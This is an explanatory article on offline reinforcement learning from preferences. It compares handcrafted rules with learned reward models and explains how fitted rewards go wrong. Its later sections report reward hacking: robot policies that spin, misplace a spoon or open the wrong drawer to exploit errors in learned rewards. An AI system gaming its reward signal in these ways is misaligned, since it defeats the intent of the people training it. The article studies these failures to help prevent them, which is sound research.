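# Handcrafted preference signals and learned reward models in offline sequential decision tasks

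## Logged trajectories, preferences and reward models

A handcrafted preference signal is a written rule that ranks one recorded run of a task above another, such as "the trip with less speeding is better". A learned reward model is a function that engineers fit to rankings so that it gives a numerical score to runs or to moments within them. Both are used in offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves a decision-making system from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trial and error. The record seldom includes how good the behaviour was, so somebody has to supply that judgement before training can improve on it.

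A company that runs self-driving delivery vans might have software that already gets parcels to the right address and a log of several thousand past trips. On some trips the van kept to the speed limit and gave cyclists room. On others it arrived just as reliably but took corners fast and braked late. The company wants every trip to look like the careful ones, but it has to work from the log because it cannot let the vans learn by trial and error in traffic. Doing so could endanger road users, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, much as it could harm patients in health care or damage costly equipment in industrial control.

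### States, actions and returns

The van's state at each moment consists of its position and speed, the traffic around it and the colour of the lights. The van takes an action, such as steering or braking, and the state changes. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run of the task, here one trip. A segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory. The policy is the rule or network that chooses an action in each state. It usually does this by giving each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

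A reward is a number for a single step, high when the step helps and low when it hurts. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Most work discounts it, so that later rewards count for less, by a factor γ slightly below one:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty for a collision ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same penalty now. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Safety researchers often measure harms, such as speeding or hitting an obstacle, separately as a cost, and treat a trajectory as safe when its total cost stays under a threshold.

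Behaviour cloning, the simplest use of the log, needs neither number. It trains the policy to predict the logged action for each recorded state, so it copies the late braking too, and small errors can build up over a long task. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to refine driving policies after cloning, describes a car whose slight drift from the lane centre grows until it leaves the drivable area, because the training data contain few recoveries to learn from. The survey also points out that two paths can be equally far from an expert's path even when one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking, so a loss that measures only distance treats them alike.

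If the company cloned only the careful trips, it would waste whatever the careless trips show about what to avoid. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to standard imitation learning in *PREFINE*.

### Offline training, coverage and pessimism

Offline training means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged trajectories, with no new interaction with the environment. Behaviour cloning, its most cautious form, copies the behaviour policy (whatever produced the log). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* places the methods on a continuum from exact copying to full reinforcement learning, which is free to depart from the behaviour policy. Most of the interest is in methods between these two. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim as going beyond naive imitation by finding and exploiting the good parts of the behaviour policy.

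When the van drives differently from the vans in the log, it reaches states for which the log contains little or no data. Researchers call this distributional shift, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early tutorial, treats it as the field's key challenge.

How much harm this does depends on coverage, which is how well the logged data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The strongest assumption, all-policy coverage, requires enough data on every policy under consideration. For the vans, that would include policies that drive onto the pavement, so no sensible log meets it. Single-policy coverage requires only that the log cover one particular policy well. *A Tutorial* (2025), on offline reinforcement learning theory, explains that with such partial data, an algorithm can assign unrealistically high values to rare or unseen actions.

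The usual remedy is pessimism, which assigns low value to actions that the logged data do not support. Suppose the log holds five hundred left turns out of the depot with a decent average result, and three U-turns that happened to go very well. A plain average favours the U-turn. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the two confidence intervals and chooses the left turn. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that pessimistic algorithms can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but this guarantee does not extend to better policies that are missing from the log.

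Fine-tuning adds another safeguard by starting from a policy that already works, called the reference policy, and keeping the new policy close to it, often through a penalty that grows as the two policies' action probabilities diverge. For the vans, this protects the ability to deliver parcels while the driving style changes.

### From comparisons to a reward

The van log has no rewards, and writing down a formula for good driving is hard. Verma and colleagues suggest that people can more naturally say which of two drives was safer than rate one drive at 7.3 out of 10. A preference label records a judgment that one trajectory, segment or action is better than another. Collecting labels offline is also safe, since the segments already exist and the annotator only has to watch a replay. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*,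 built their method, OPRL, around that observation.

To get from comparisons to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference in returns:

$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{e^{R_\psi(\tau^1)}}{e^{R_\psi(\tau^1)}+e^{R_\psi(\tau^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(R_\psi(\tau^1)-R_\psi(\tau^2)\right)}}$$

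$R_\psi(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards $r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$ along the trajectory, and ψ denotes the adjustable parameters of the reward function, normally a neural network. If the two trips have equal returns, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is one half. If the first trip's return is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88, and if it is higher by 4, about 0.98. Some versions divide the returns by a temperature, which controls how strongly a given difference in return affects the probability. The sum is usually undiscounted, even in papers that later train policies to maximise a discounted return.

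Fitting the reward means choosing ψ so that the labels become probable. With y = 1 when the annotator prefers the first trajectory and y = 0 when they prefer the second, the logistic loss, averaged over the labelled pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)+(1-y)\log P(\tau^2\succ\tau^1)\right]$$

If the model gives the preferred trip a probability of 0.88, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the label is reversed, the same pair adds about 2.13, and training then raises the rewards along the preferred trip and lowers those along the other. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly with confidence barely change it. For ties, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets y to 0.5, which pulls the two returns together, while *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024)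 leaves such pairs out of the reward training.

The formula depends only on differences in return. Adding ten points to every trip's return leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so no number of labels could reveal the shift. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that this ambiguity is harmless because the shift does not affect which policy is best.

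Credit assignment, or working out which steps made a trajectory better or worse, is harder. An annotator may prefer one trip because of a single late brake in the other, but the label applies to whole trips and the formula uses only each trip's total reward, so one comparison cannot show that the late brake was the fault. If late braking appears in many of the rejected trips, the reward model can gradually learn to penalize it.

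### The two-stage pipeline

The standard approach is to fit a reward and then optimise it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical design of existing offline preference methods. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes it similarly before proposing an alternative. For the van company, the standard approach would work as follows.

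1. Collect labels. An annotator compares pairs of segments from the log. The pairs can be random, or the algorithm can select them: one version of OPRL fits several reward networks from different random starting points and next requests a label for the pair on which their predictions disagree most.
2. Fit a reward to the labels with the logistic loss. Yuan and colleagues hold back a tenth of the labelled pairs and keep the version of the network that predicts those best.
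3. Relabel the log. The fitted model gives a reward to every recorded step, including the great majority that no annotator ever saw. In one of OPRL's maze tasks, fifteen labelled pairs stand behind the rewards for a million recorded steps.
4. Run offline reinforcement learning on the relabelled log. Many standard algorithms will do. Implicit Q-Learning, which both Yuan and colleagues and Venkataraman and colleagues use, estimates the long-run value of recorded actions and then trains the policy to imitate them unequally, with more weight on actions that look better than their state's overall value.

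The preference labels are not used after the second step. The policy then depends on the reward model's estimates, and nothing in the relabelled log distinguishes correct estimates from mistaken ones. The reward-estimation problem is the difficulty of using limited preference labels to learn a reward that stays correct when a policy optimises against it.

Direct preference training skips the reward model and updates the policy on the preference labels. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which came from work on language models.

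### Who supplies the label, and what becomes of it

The company must make two independent decisions that are easy to confuse. It must choose whether the preference labels come from a written rule, a person, or a learned judge, such as a large model that can answer questions about images. It must also decide whether to fit a reward model to those labels. The driving survey by Yang and colleagues similarly treats differences between training losses as mainly a matter of optimisation, separate from where the supervision comes from.

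In OPRL's main benchmark runs, a rule labels the segment with the higher true return as preferred, and OPRL then fits a reward model to these labels. The rule requires the true reward, which is available in the benchmark but hidden from the learner. The van company has no true reward to use for labeling. PREFINE also starts from a rule, which sorts logged trajectories into preferred and non-preferred using a threshold on total cost, but it trains the policy directly on the sorted trajectories, without a reward model or cost model.

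Methods that use human feedback also differ in whether they fit a reward model or train the policy directly. Yuan and colleagues' PrefMoE fits its reward model to comparisons from crowdsourced annotators. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) asked people to compare simulated drives on how well they completed the task and, in a separate pass, to mark them safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on both kinds of feedback.

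Learned judges are the newest source of preferences. Venkataraman and colleagues show a vision-language model two images from the log with a text description of the task, ask which image better achieves the goal, and fit a reward to the answers. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask much the same question about pairs of segments, showing three frames from each, and train the policy directly on the answers. They call their method PLARE and present it in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*.

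| Source of the label | Reward model fitted to the labels | Policy trained directly on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | OPRL, benchmark runs (Shin and colleagues) | PREFINE (Verma and colleagues) |
| Person | PrefMoE (Yuan and colleagues) | PreSa, driving study (Gong and colleagues) |
| Learned judge | Offline RL-VLM-F (Venkataraman and colleagues) | PLARE (Luu and colleagues) |

A method's column depends on its algorithm and its row on the experiment. OPRL moves down to the second row in a pilot study where six volunteers gave the labels. PreSa moves up to the first in its benchmark runs, where Gong and colleagues computed preferences from recorded rewards and safety labels from recorded costs. A reader who sees "human preferences" in an abstract therefore still has to check where each experiment's labels came from.

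The separation also distinguishes two kinds of error. Labels can be wrong because the rule is crude, the annotator is tired or the judge misreads the images, and a reward fitted to correct labels can still be wrong. PLARE removes the fitted reward but keeps the judge's mistakes, and Luu and colleagues tune their training partly to withstand them. Replacing the judge with a written rule while still fitting a reward would remove the judge's misreadings but keep the estimation step.

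### Writing the reward by hand

A third option is for an engineer to write the numerical reward directly, without any preferences. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, driving researchers often do this, using either their own weighted components or an existing benchmark score. The NAVSIM benchmark's score, for example, combines collision avoidance, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress.

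This resembles a handcrafted preference, since in both cases a person writes a rule and a computer applies it, but here the rule has to specify more. Suppose the company awards one point for every hundred metres of progress and deducts five for each hard brake. Half a kilometre of progress then makes up for one hard brake, whether or not anyone intended that, and the policy will trade one for the other at that rate. The rule "total cost below 40 beats total cost above 40" sets no such rate between progress and safety. It also doesn't rank two trips that both come in under 40, or specify how much worse a cost of 400 is than a cost of 41.

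Any numerical score can be turned into preferences by preferring the higher-scoring option. DriveDPO, a driving method in the same survey, builds its preference signal from rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving. The original scores cannot be recovered from preferences without further assumptions, because countless different scores produce the same ranking. A handwritten reward enters training at the relabelling step and needs no fitting, whereas a handcrafted preference enters at the labelling step, and the company still has to choose between fitting a reward to it and training the policy on it directly.

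## How a reward estimated from preferences can be wrong

When several rewards fit the same preference labels, which one is learned depends on the form of the network and on an assumption about how the labeller chose. The learned reward can therefore be wrong even if every label is correct. In many of the experiments below, every label was correct because a program computed it from the benchmark's true reward.

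### Too few labels

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people to steer a simulated delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then collected 1,812 preferences between short segments of driving from 50 people. Rewards fitted to about 180 or more of these preferences always led to near-optimal driving, but some rewards fitted to sets of 18 to 90 did not.

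The grid is small, and harder tasks need more labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the fitted reward predicted 97.1 per cent of held-out labels. But it scored the policy trained on it higher than a policy trained on the true reward (1,608 against 1,101), although the second policy's true return was more than twice as high. With 52,326 comparisons, the fitted reward scored the better policy higher.

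Scarcity is the one kind of error that more labels of the same sort will cure. The others can survive any number of them.

### Rewards that fit the labels equally well

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what would remain unknown about a reward if the labeller compared every possible pair an unlimited number of times. The labels determine the reward of every step that can occur if the pairs include fragments of every length, down to single steps, and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

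This result depends on the labeller making mistakes, because the error rate shows how far apart the two returns are. If a labeller picks the better segment 88 times in 100, the returns differ by about 2. A written rule always picks the better segment, so its labels show only which return is higher.

An example from Knox and colleagues, applied here to the van, shows why the order of outcomes may not be enough. The main road is always worth 0 points. A shortcut loses 10 points half the time and gains a fixed amount the other half. Anyone who compares single outcomes without error will rank the lucky shortcut first, the main road second and the unlucky shortcut last, whether the gain is 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. But the van should take the shortcut if the gain is 11, because it then gains half a point on average, and not if the gain is 9, because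 it then loses half a point on average.

A second ambiguity is that preferences between segments of equal length cannot show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Both segments gain the same amount, so the labels stay the same. Adding ten points to every trip does not change which policy is best, but adding a constant to every step can if trips vary in length. Knox and colleagues describe a grid task in which the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward for every step rises by two points, the agent gains one point for each step it stays away from the goal, so the best policy never reaches it. They found that, without a correction, rewards fitted in the standard way performed catastrophically in tasks of this kind. They also suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode run for the same number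 of steps.

### A wrong model of how people choose

The Bradley-Terry formula, as the standard pipeline uses it, assumes that people compare the rewards collected inside each segment. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their illustrations, the first segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first segment has the higher return because the car has lost nothing yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

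Their alternative is regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]=-\sum_{t}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here σ is a segment, V\*(s) is the best expected return obtainable from state s, and Q\*(s,a) is the best expected return obtainable after first taking action a in that state. The optimal advantage, A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The car heading for the wall has high regret because each moment it doesn't brake lowers the best return it can still obtain.

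On the 1,812 human preferences, the regret model had an average logistic loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 per cent to the person's actual choice, and the return model about 54 per cent. The gap is modest, and neither model predicts people well. But with the smaller sets of labels, rewards fitted under the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often.

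If people choose by regret, many published reward models rest on a false assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024) that the mistake is often harmless, which would explain why the models work anyway. The fitting procedure finds a number for each step such that the sums explain the choices. When the choices come from regret, that number is the advantage, and the engineer then gives it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward.

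In every state the best action has an advantage of zero, and no action has more. The highest possible total is therefore zero, which an agent gets by taking a best action every time. This means that a policy that maximises the advantage as if it were the reward is also optimal under the true reward. The policy may also be easier to learn from the advantage. In the grid task that subtracts a point for each step, the true reward is the same for every move, so the agent has to reach the goal before it learns anything. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, since the agent takes one step moving away and another coming back. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

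The argument holds for the exact advantage, but a fitted advantage has errors. If the best action in some states has a fitted value of 0.1, a loop through those states adds a little reward on every lap, and the policy circles forever. If every loop has a negative total, the policy ends the episode as soon as it can, even where continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the fitted advantage as a reward with simply taking the action with the highest fitted advantage. Over 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, the two methods performed differently in only 75, and the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Padding the segments that finish early with extra steps worth zero moved the best actions' values towards zero, though not all the way. The preferences in these runs came from a program that followed the regret model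 exactly, so the result shows that this particular mistake can do little harm but doesn't cover other mistakes people may make.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more harmful error. Suppose people judge a short segment by its reward plus the reward they expect to follow, and the reward model can score only states. Under certain conditions on the comparisons, the standard fit then returns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward. For the van, being on the motorway is valuable because it leads to the parcels' destination. If a policy receives this value as reward at every step, it can gain by staying on the motorway. The advantage avoids this problem because it subtracts the value of the state the van was already in, so the van earns nothing by staying in a valuable state.

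Another approach is to get labellers to follow whichever preference model the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing labellers the computed return or regret of each segment worked well, but computing either requires the reward that the preferences are meant to help estimate. Training people to apply a given model also worked well, but in a follow-up experiment in a new domain, the training did not carry over for one of the models, possibly because the procedure tired participants. Rewording the question had smaller effects, which were statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

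Even when the engineer knows how the labeller chooses because the rule is written down, the Bradley-Terry model can describe those choices incorrectly. The van company's cost threshold of 40 always ranks a trip costing 39 above one costing 41, but does not rank a trip costing 41 against one costing 400. No score that depends smoothly on cost reproduces that pattern exactly.

### Step rewards from whole-trajectory labels

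A label on a whole trip leaves the fitting procedure free to decide where in the trip the credit or blame belongs. Skalse and colleagues give the exact extent of this freedom. Even with unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, the labels cannot distinguish a reward r from

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state that takes the same value at every starting state and is zero at the end. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

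Suppose a van receives a reward of −5 for braking late at a junction and 0 for slowing gently, with no discounting. A shaped reward could instead give −5 earlier, when the van enters the approach too fast, then 0 for braking late and 5 for slowing gently. Under both versions, the late-braking trip totals −5 and the gentle one totals 0, and once the van is in the approach, slowing gently is 5 points better than braking late. This ambiguity therefore doesn't change the best policy.

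With a limited number of labels, the estimated reward may penalize the wrong feature in a way that changes which policy is best. If most of the rejected trips took place in rain, a penalty on rain explains the labels about as well as a penalty on late braking, and no shaping function turns one into the other. Shorter segments help because a five-second clip contains fewer features that could explain a rejection. But a clip can end just before a crash, which again raises the question of how people choose between clips.

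For that reason, the experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) use preferences over full trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder. In tasks without randomness, return and regret give the same ranking of two trajectories that start and end in the same states, so the choice between the two models doesn't matter.

### Features that merely correlate with success

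Let z₁ be the progress a robot makes on its task during a run and z₂ its speed. The true return is z₁ alone. An engineer fits a reward of the form

$$\hat R=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$$

to labels on a log in which, as it happens, progress and speed are equal in every trajectory. Each logged run then has a fitted return of (w₁ + w₂)z₁, so the labels can at most fix the sum of the two weights. Suppose they fix it at 1. Three of the rewards that remain are these:

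| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Good run, (z₁, z₂) = (1, 1) | Spinning run, (z₁, z₂) = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true reward | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |

All three fit every label. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the good run scores 1 and a run that spins on the spot scores 2, though their true returns are 1 and 0. The spinning run scores higher than the good run whenever the weight on speed is above one quarter. A penalty on the squared size of the weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, selects (0.5, 0.5) from all the pairs that sum to 1.

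Testing the fitted reward on held-back labelled pairs does not expose the error. Those runs come from the same log and also have equal progress and speed, so the fitted reward predicts their labels as well as the true reward does. Adding more labels on the same log does not help either. A single comparison of the good run with the spinning run would bring the weight on speed below one quarter, but nobody recorded a spinning run.

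The same thing happens with features that are easier to name. *GIFT* (2026), which concerns rewards learned from human input such as demonstrations, describes a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn a reward for avoiding laptops, when the person meant that it should keep liquids away from things that water damages.

### The spinning arm and the misplaced spoon

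Tien and colleagues produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks, with far more labels than most projects can collect. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task they took an expert policy, mixed in random actions at six rates, and recorded 324 trajectories. They paired every trajectory with every other and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs without noise. They then fitted a small neural network to the labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

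Tien and colleagues fitted the reward offline but trained the policies online, with a million steps of trial and error in the simulator. The policies could therefore move far from the recorded behaviour whenever this increased the fitted reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on fitted reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 |
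| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The success rates are averages over three training runs. In all three tasks, the fitted reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so weak policy training does not explain the gap. In Reacher, the fitted reward was 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the successful one, while their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6.

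The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin fast. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the motors use. The reward model also received the arm's angular velocity, which was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded data. The model gave velocity a small positive weight, which hardly mattered at the recorded speeds. Spinning raised the velocity far beyond those speeds, and its contribution then outweighed everything else in the predicted reward. The same model had correctly ranked a recorded run that reached the target above one in which the arm only folded up.

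In Feeding, the error involved a feature that does matter. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs, so the distance between them and the signed difference between their positions rose and fell together. The network learned the signed difference instead of the distance. As a result, a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth earns more reward than one at the mouth, though it is as far away as a spoon ten centimetres in front. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and sometimes past it. The reward learned for the scratching task had a similar sign error, and that robot also gained reward by turning the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

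Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model helped greatly in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. It did not help in Feeding, because the signed difference is a relevant input that the reward model used wrongly. Hiding a relevant input was worse. In a separate Feeding comparison, the success rate was 0.973 when the reward model had information about what happened to the food and 0.040 when it did not. Without that information, the robot spilled the food on the way and brought an empty spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward also lacked the information but succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so its absence harmed the reward fitting rather than the policy's ability to do the task.

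A small share of wrong labels made the learned policy much worse. Tien and colleagues simulated one labeller with the Bradley-Terry model, so it erred mostly on pairs that were nearly equal. Fewer than 3 per cent of its labels were wrong in the datasets where they counted the errors. The reward fitted to these labels matched or beat the reward fitted to noise-free labels in test accuracy, but it led to a far worse policy. Some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy also led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent. On this evidence, held-out accuracy is close to useless for choosing between reward models that all do well on it.

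Using a larger network did not reliably make the estimated reward more accurate. In one comparison, a larger network's estimate was closer to the true reward than a small network's on the recorded states (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233 on a standard measure), but further from it on the states that the policies visited during training (0.707 against 0.598).

The two-feature example suggests letting the policy spin, recording it, and asking for a label. Tien and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this over 50 rounds. In each round they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against one another and against the original data, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Tien and colleagues do not establish why. The van company could not use this approach anyway, because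 it has to work from its log.

In the Itch Scratching task, only one change that Tien and colleagues tried helped. The policy succeeded much more often when they gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The model could have computed this from the positions and forces it already received, but they suspect it learned simple correlations that held throughout a run instead. Writing that indicator by hand already involves writing a good part of a handcrafted rule.

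### Choosing better comparisons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a lightweight test bed for reward confusion with six small grid tasks, each containing a misleading feature. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. When an agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water settles too, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training, but this varies later.

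They also proposed a remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC). It works only with the recorded runs and changes which comparisons the labeller makes:

1. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights and so gives a measure of its own uncertainty.
2. IMPEC picks the recorded run whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most.
3. The labeller compares this run with a few others until it has a place in a single ordered chain.
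4. Since a run that beats the fifth in the chain must also beat the sixth, IMPEC derives many further labels without asking.

The standard fit and IMPEC had the same budget, 300 comparisons on four of the tasks and 600 on the two harder ones. As in the robot experiments, Chen and colleagues fitted the reward offline and then trained the policy online. These are the average true returns over five random seeds, with their standard deviations:

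| Task | Standard fit | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Lava, changing goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Go to door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 0.37 |

Only one of the six differences passes the usual 0.05 threshold, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence not particularly strong. The standard fit has large spreads because the model found the right goal in some runs and the misleading one in others, so the same data and method can give a good reward or a bad one depending on the random seed. In a further test with 25 seeds, 6 runs failed with the standard fit and 2 with IMPEC (p = 0.082).

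More data did help, as the standard fit became as steady as IMPEC with 1,500 labelled pairs, five times IMPEC's whole budget. That fits the two-feature example, because the misleading features in Confusing Minigrid don't follow the pattern in every run. In the tasks with a changing goal, about one training environment in ten breaks it, and a method can learn from those runs by finding them and getting them labelled. If progress equals speed in every run, IMPEC has no such runs to find. IMPEC's chain also depends on accurate answers, because one wrong comparison can introduce errors into the labels derived from it, and Chen and colleagues kept the noise low.

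### Tests from 2026

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, made the correlation perfect and also trained their policies offline. Their simulated robot was meant to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for the picking task that cube was always red. A standard reward model predicted 98.0 per cent of held-out preferences when the colours stayed the same and 54.0 per cent when they were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, so the model favoured the wrong cube in most pairs. The drop varied between tasks, and for pushing the larger cube, accuracy without images fell by barely one percentage point.

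Under their remedy, the labeller gives a reason as well as a choice, in this case "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The reward model is then trained to explain the preference using the part of each trajectory's representation that lies along this direction. In the stricter version, the remaining part must also give both trajectories the same reward. In the two-feature example, the reason would tell the model that the good run won because of its progress, which the labels cannot show.

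When the model learned picking and placing together, stated reasons raised its accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 60.0 to 82.0 per cent. Doubling the labels to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3 per cent, while the models without this method gained little from extra labels. With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78.3 per cent. But with four tasks, the stricter version of the method scored lower than the ordinary model on pulling with swapped colours, at 86.0 against 90.7 per cent. A program generated all the labels and reasons, and the reasons were always correct. Hwang and colleagues then used each reward to relabel a log of mixed quality and trained policies on it offline. The policies succeeded more often when the reward had been learned with reasons.

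A fitted reward can also raise a policy's success rate while making one kind of failure more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores a video of a robot against an instruction, by using it to fine-tune a policy online to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot opened a different drawer and left the middle one shut rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the rate of these wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

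The reward model barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures, but neither its overall accuracy nor the policy's success rate showed this. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, largely because most failures were runs in which the robot achieved very little, which are easy to score low. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher just 54 per cent of the time. The problem carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3 per cent of trials before fine-tuning, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on task completion.

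Luo and colleagues explain the result by looking at which runs an outcome can replace during training. A wrong-drawer run scores far above a run in which the robot fumbles, so training replaces fumbled runs with wrong-drawer runs as readily as with right-drawer runs, even if the right-drawer runs score slightly higher. Researchers can check for this before training, using only runs from the original policy. In a second task, which involved stacking a red cube next to a decoy, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would reward the wrong behaviour in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

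## How offline policy training magnifies reward errors

A reward model can be nearly right on every logged step and still produce a bad policy. Training selects the behaviour with the highest estimated return, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. A van company training a driving policy offline, for example, cannot try the new policy in traffic to find out which estimates are wrong.

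### Three sources of loss

Let J(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the estimated one. If π\* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy that training produces, the loss from using π̂ splits into three terms:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imperfect optimisation}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimation of the chosen policy}}$$

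Suppose the best driving policy is worth 60 points but has an estimated return of 58. Training produces a policy that is worth 45 but has an estimated return of 63, so the company loses 15 points. The error on the best policy accounts for 2 of them, overestimation of the chosen policy for 18, and imperfect optimisation for −5. The optimisation term is negative because the chosen policy has a higher estimated return than the best policy. A stronger optimiser would make that term more negative, often by finding a policy with an even larger overestimate.

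*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a similar split for errors in estimated long-run values, which combine mistakes about rewards with mistakes about what happens next. It calls the overestimation term "spurious correlation" because the errors and the chosen policy depend on the same data. It calls the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty", which no algorithm can eliminate. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on this split and focuses on controlling spurious correlation.

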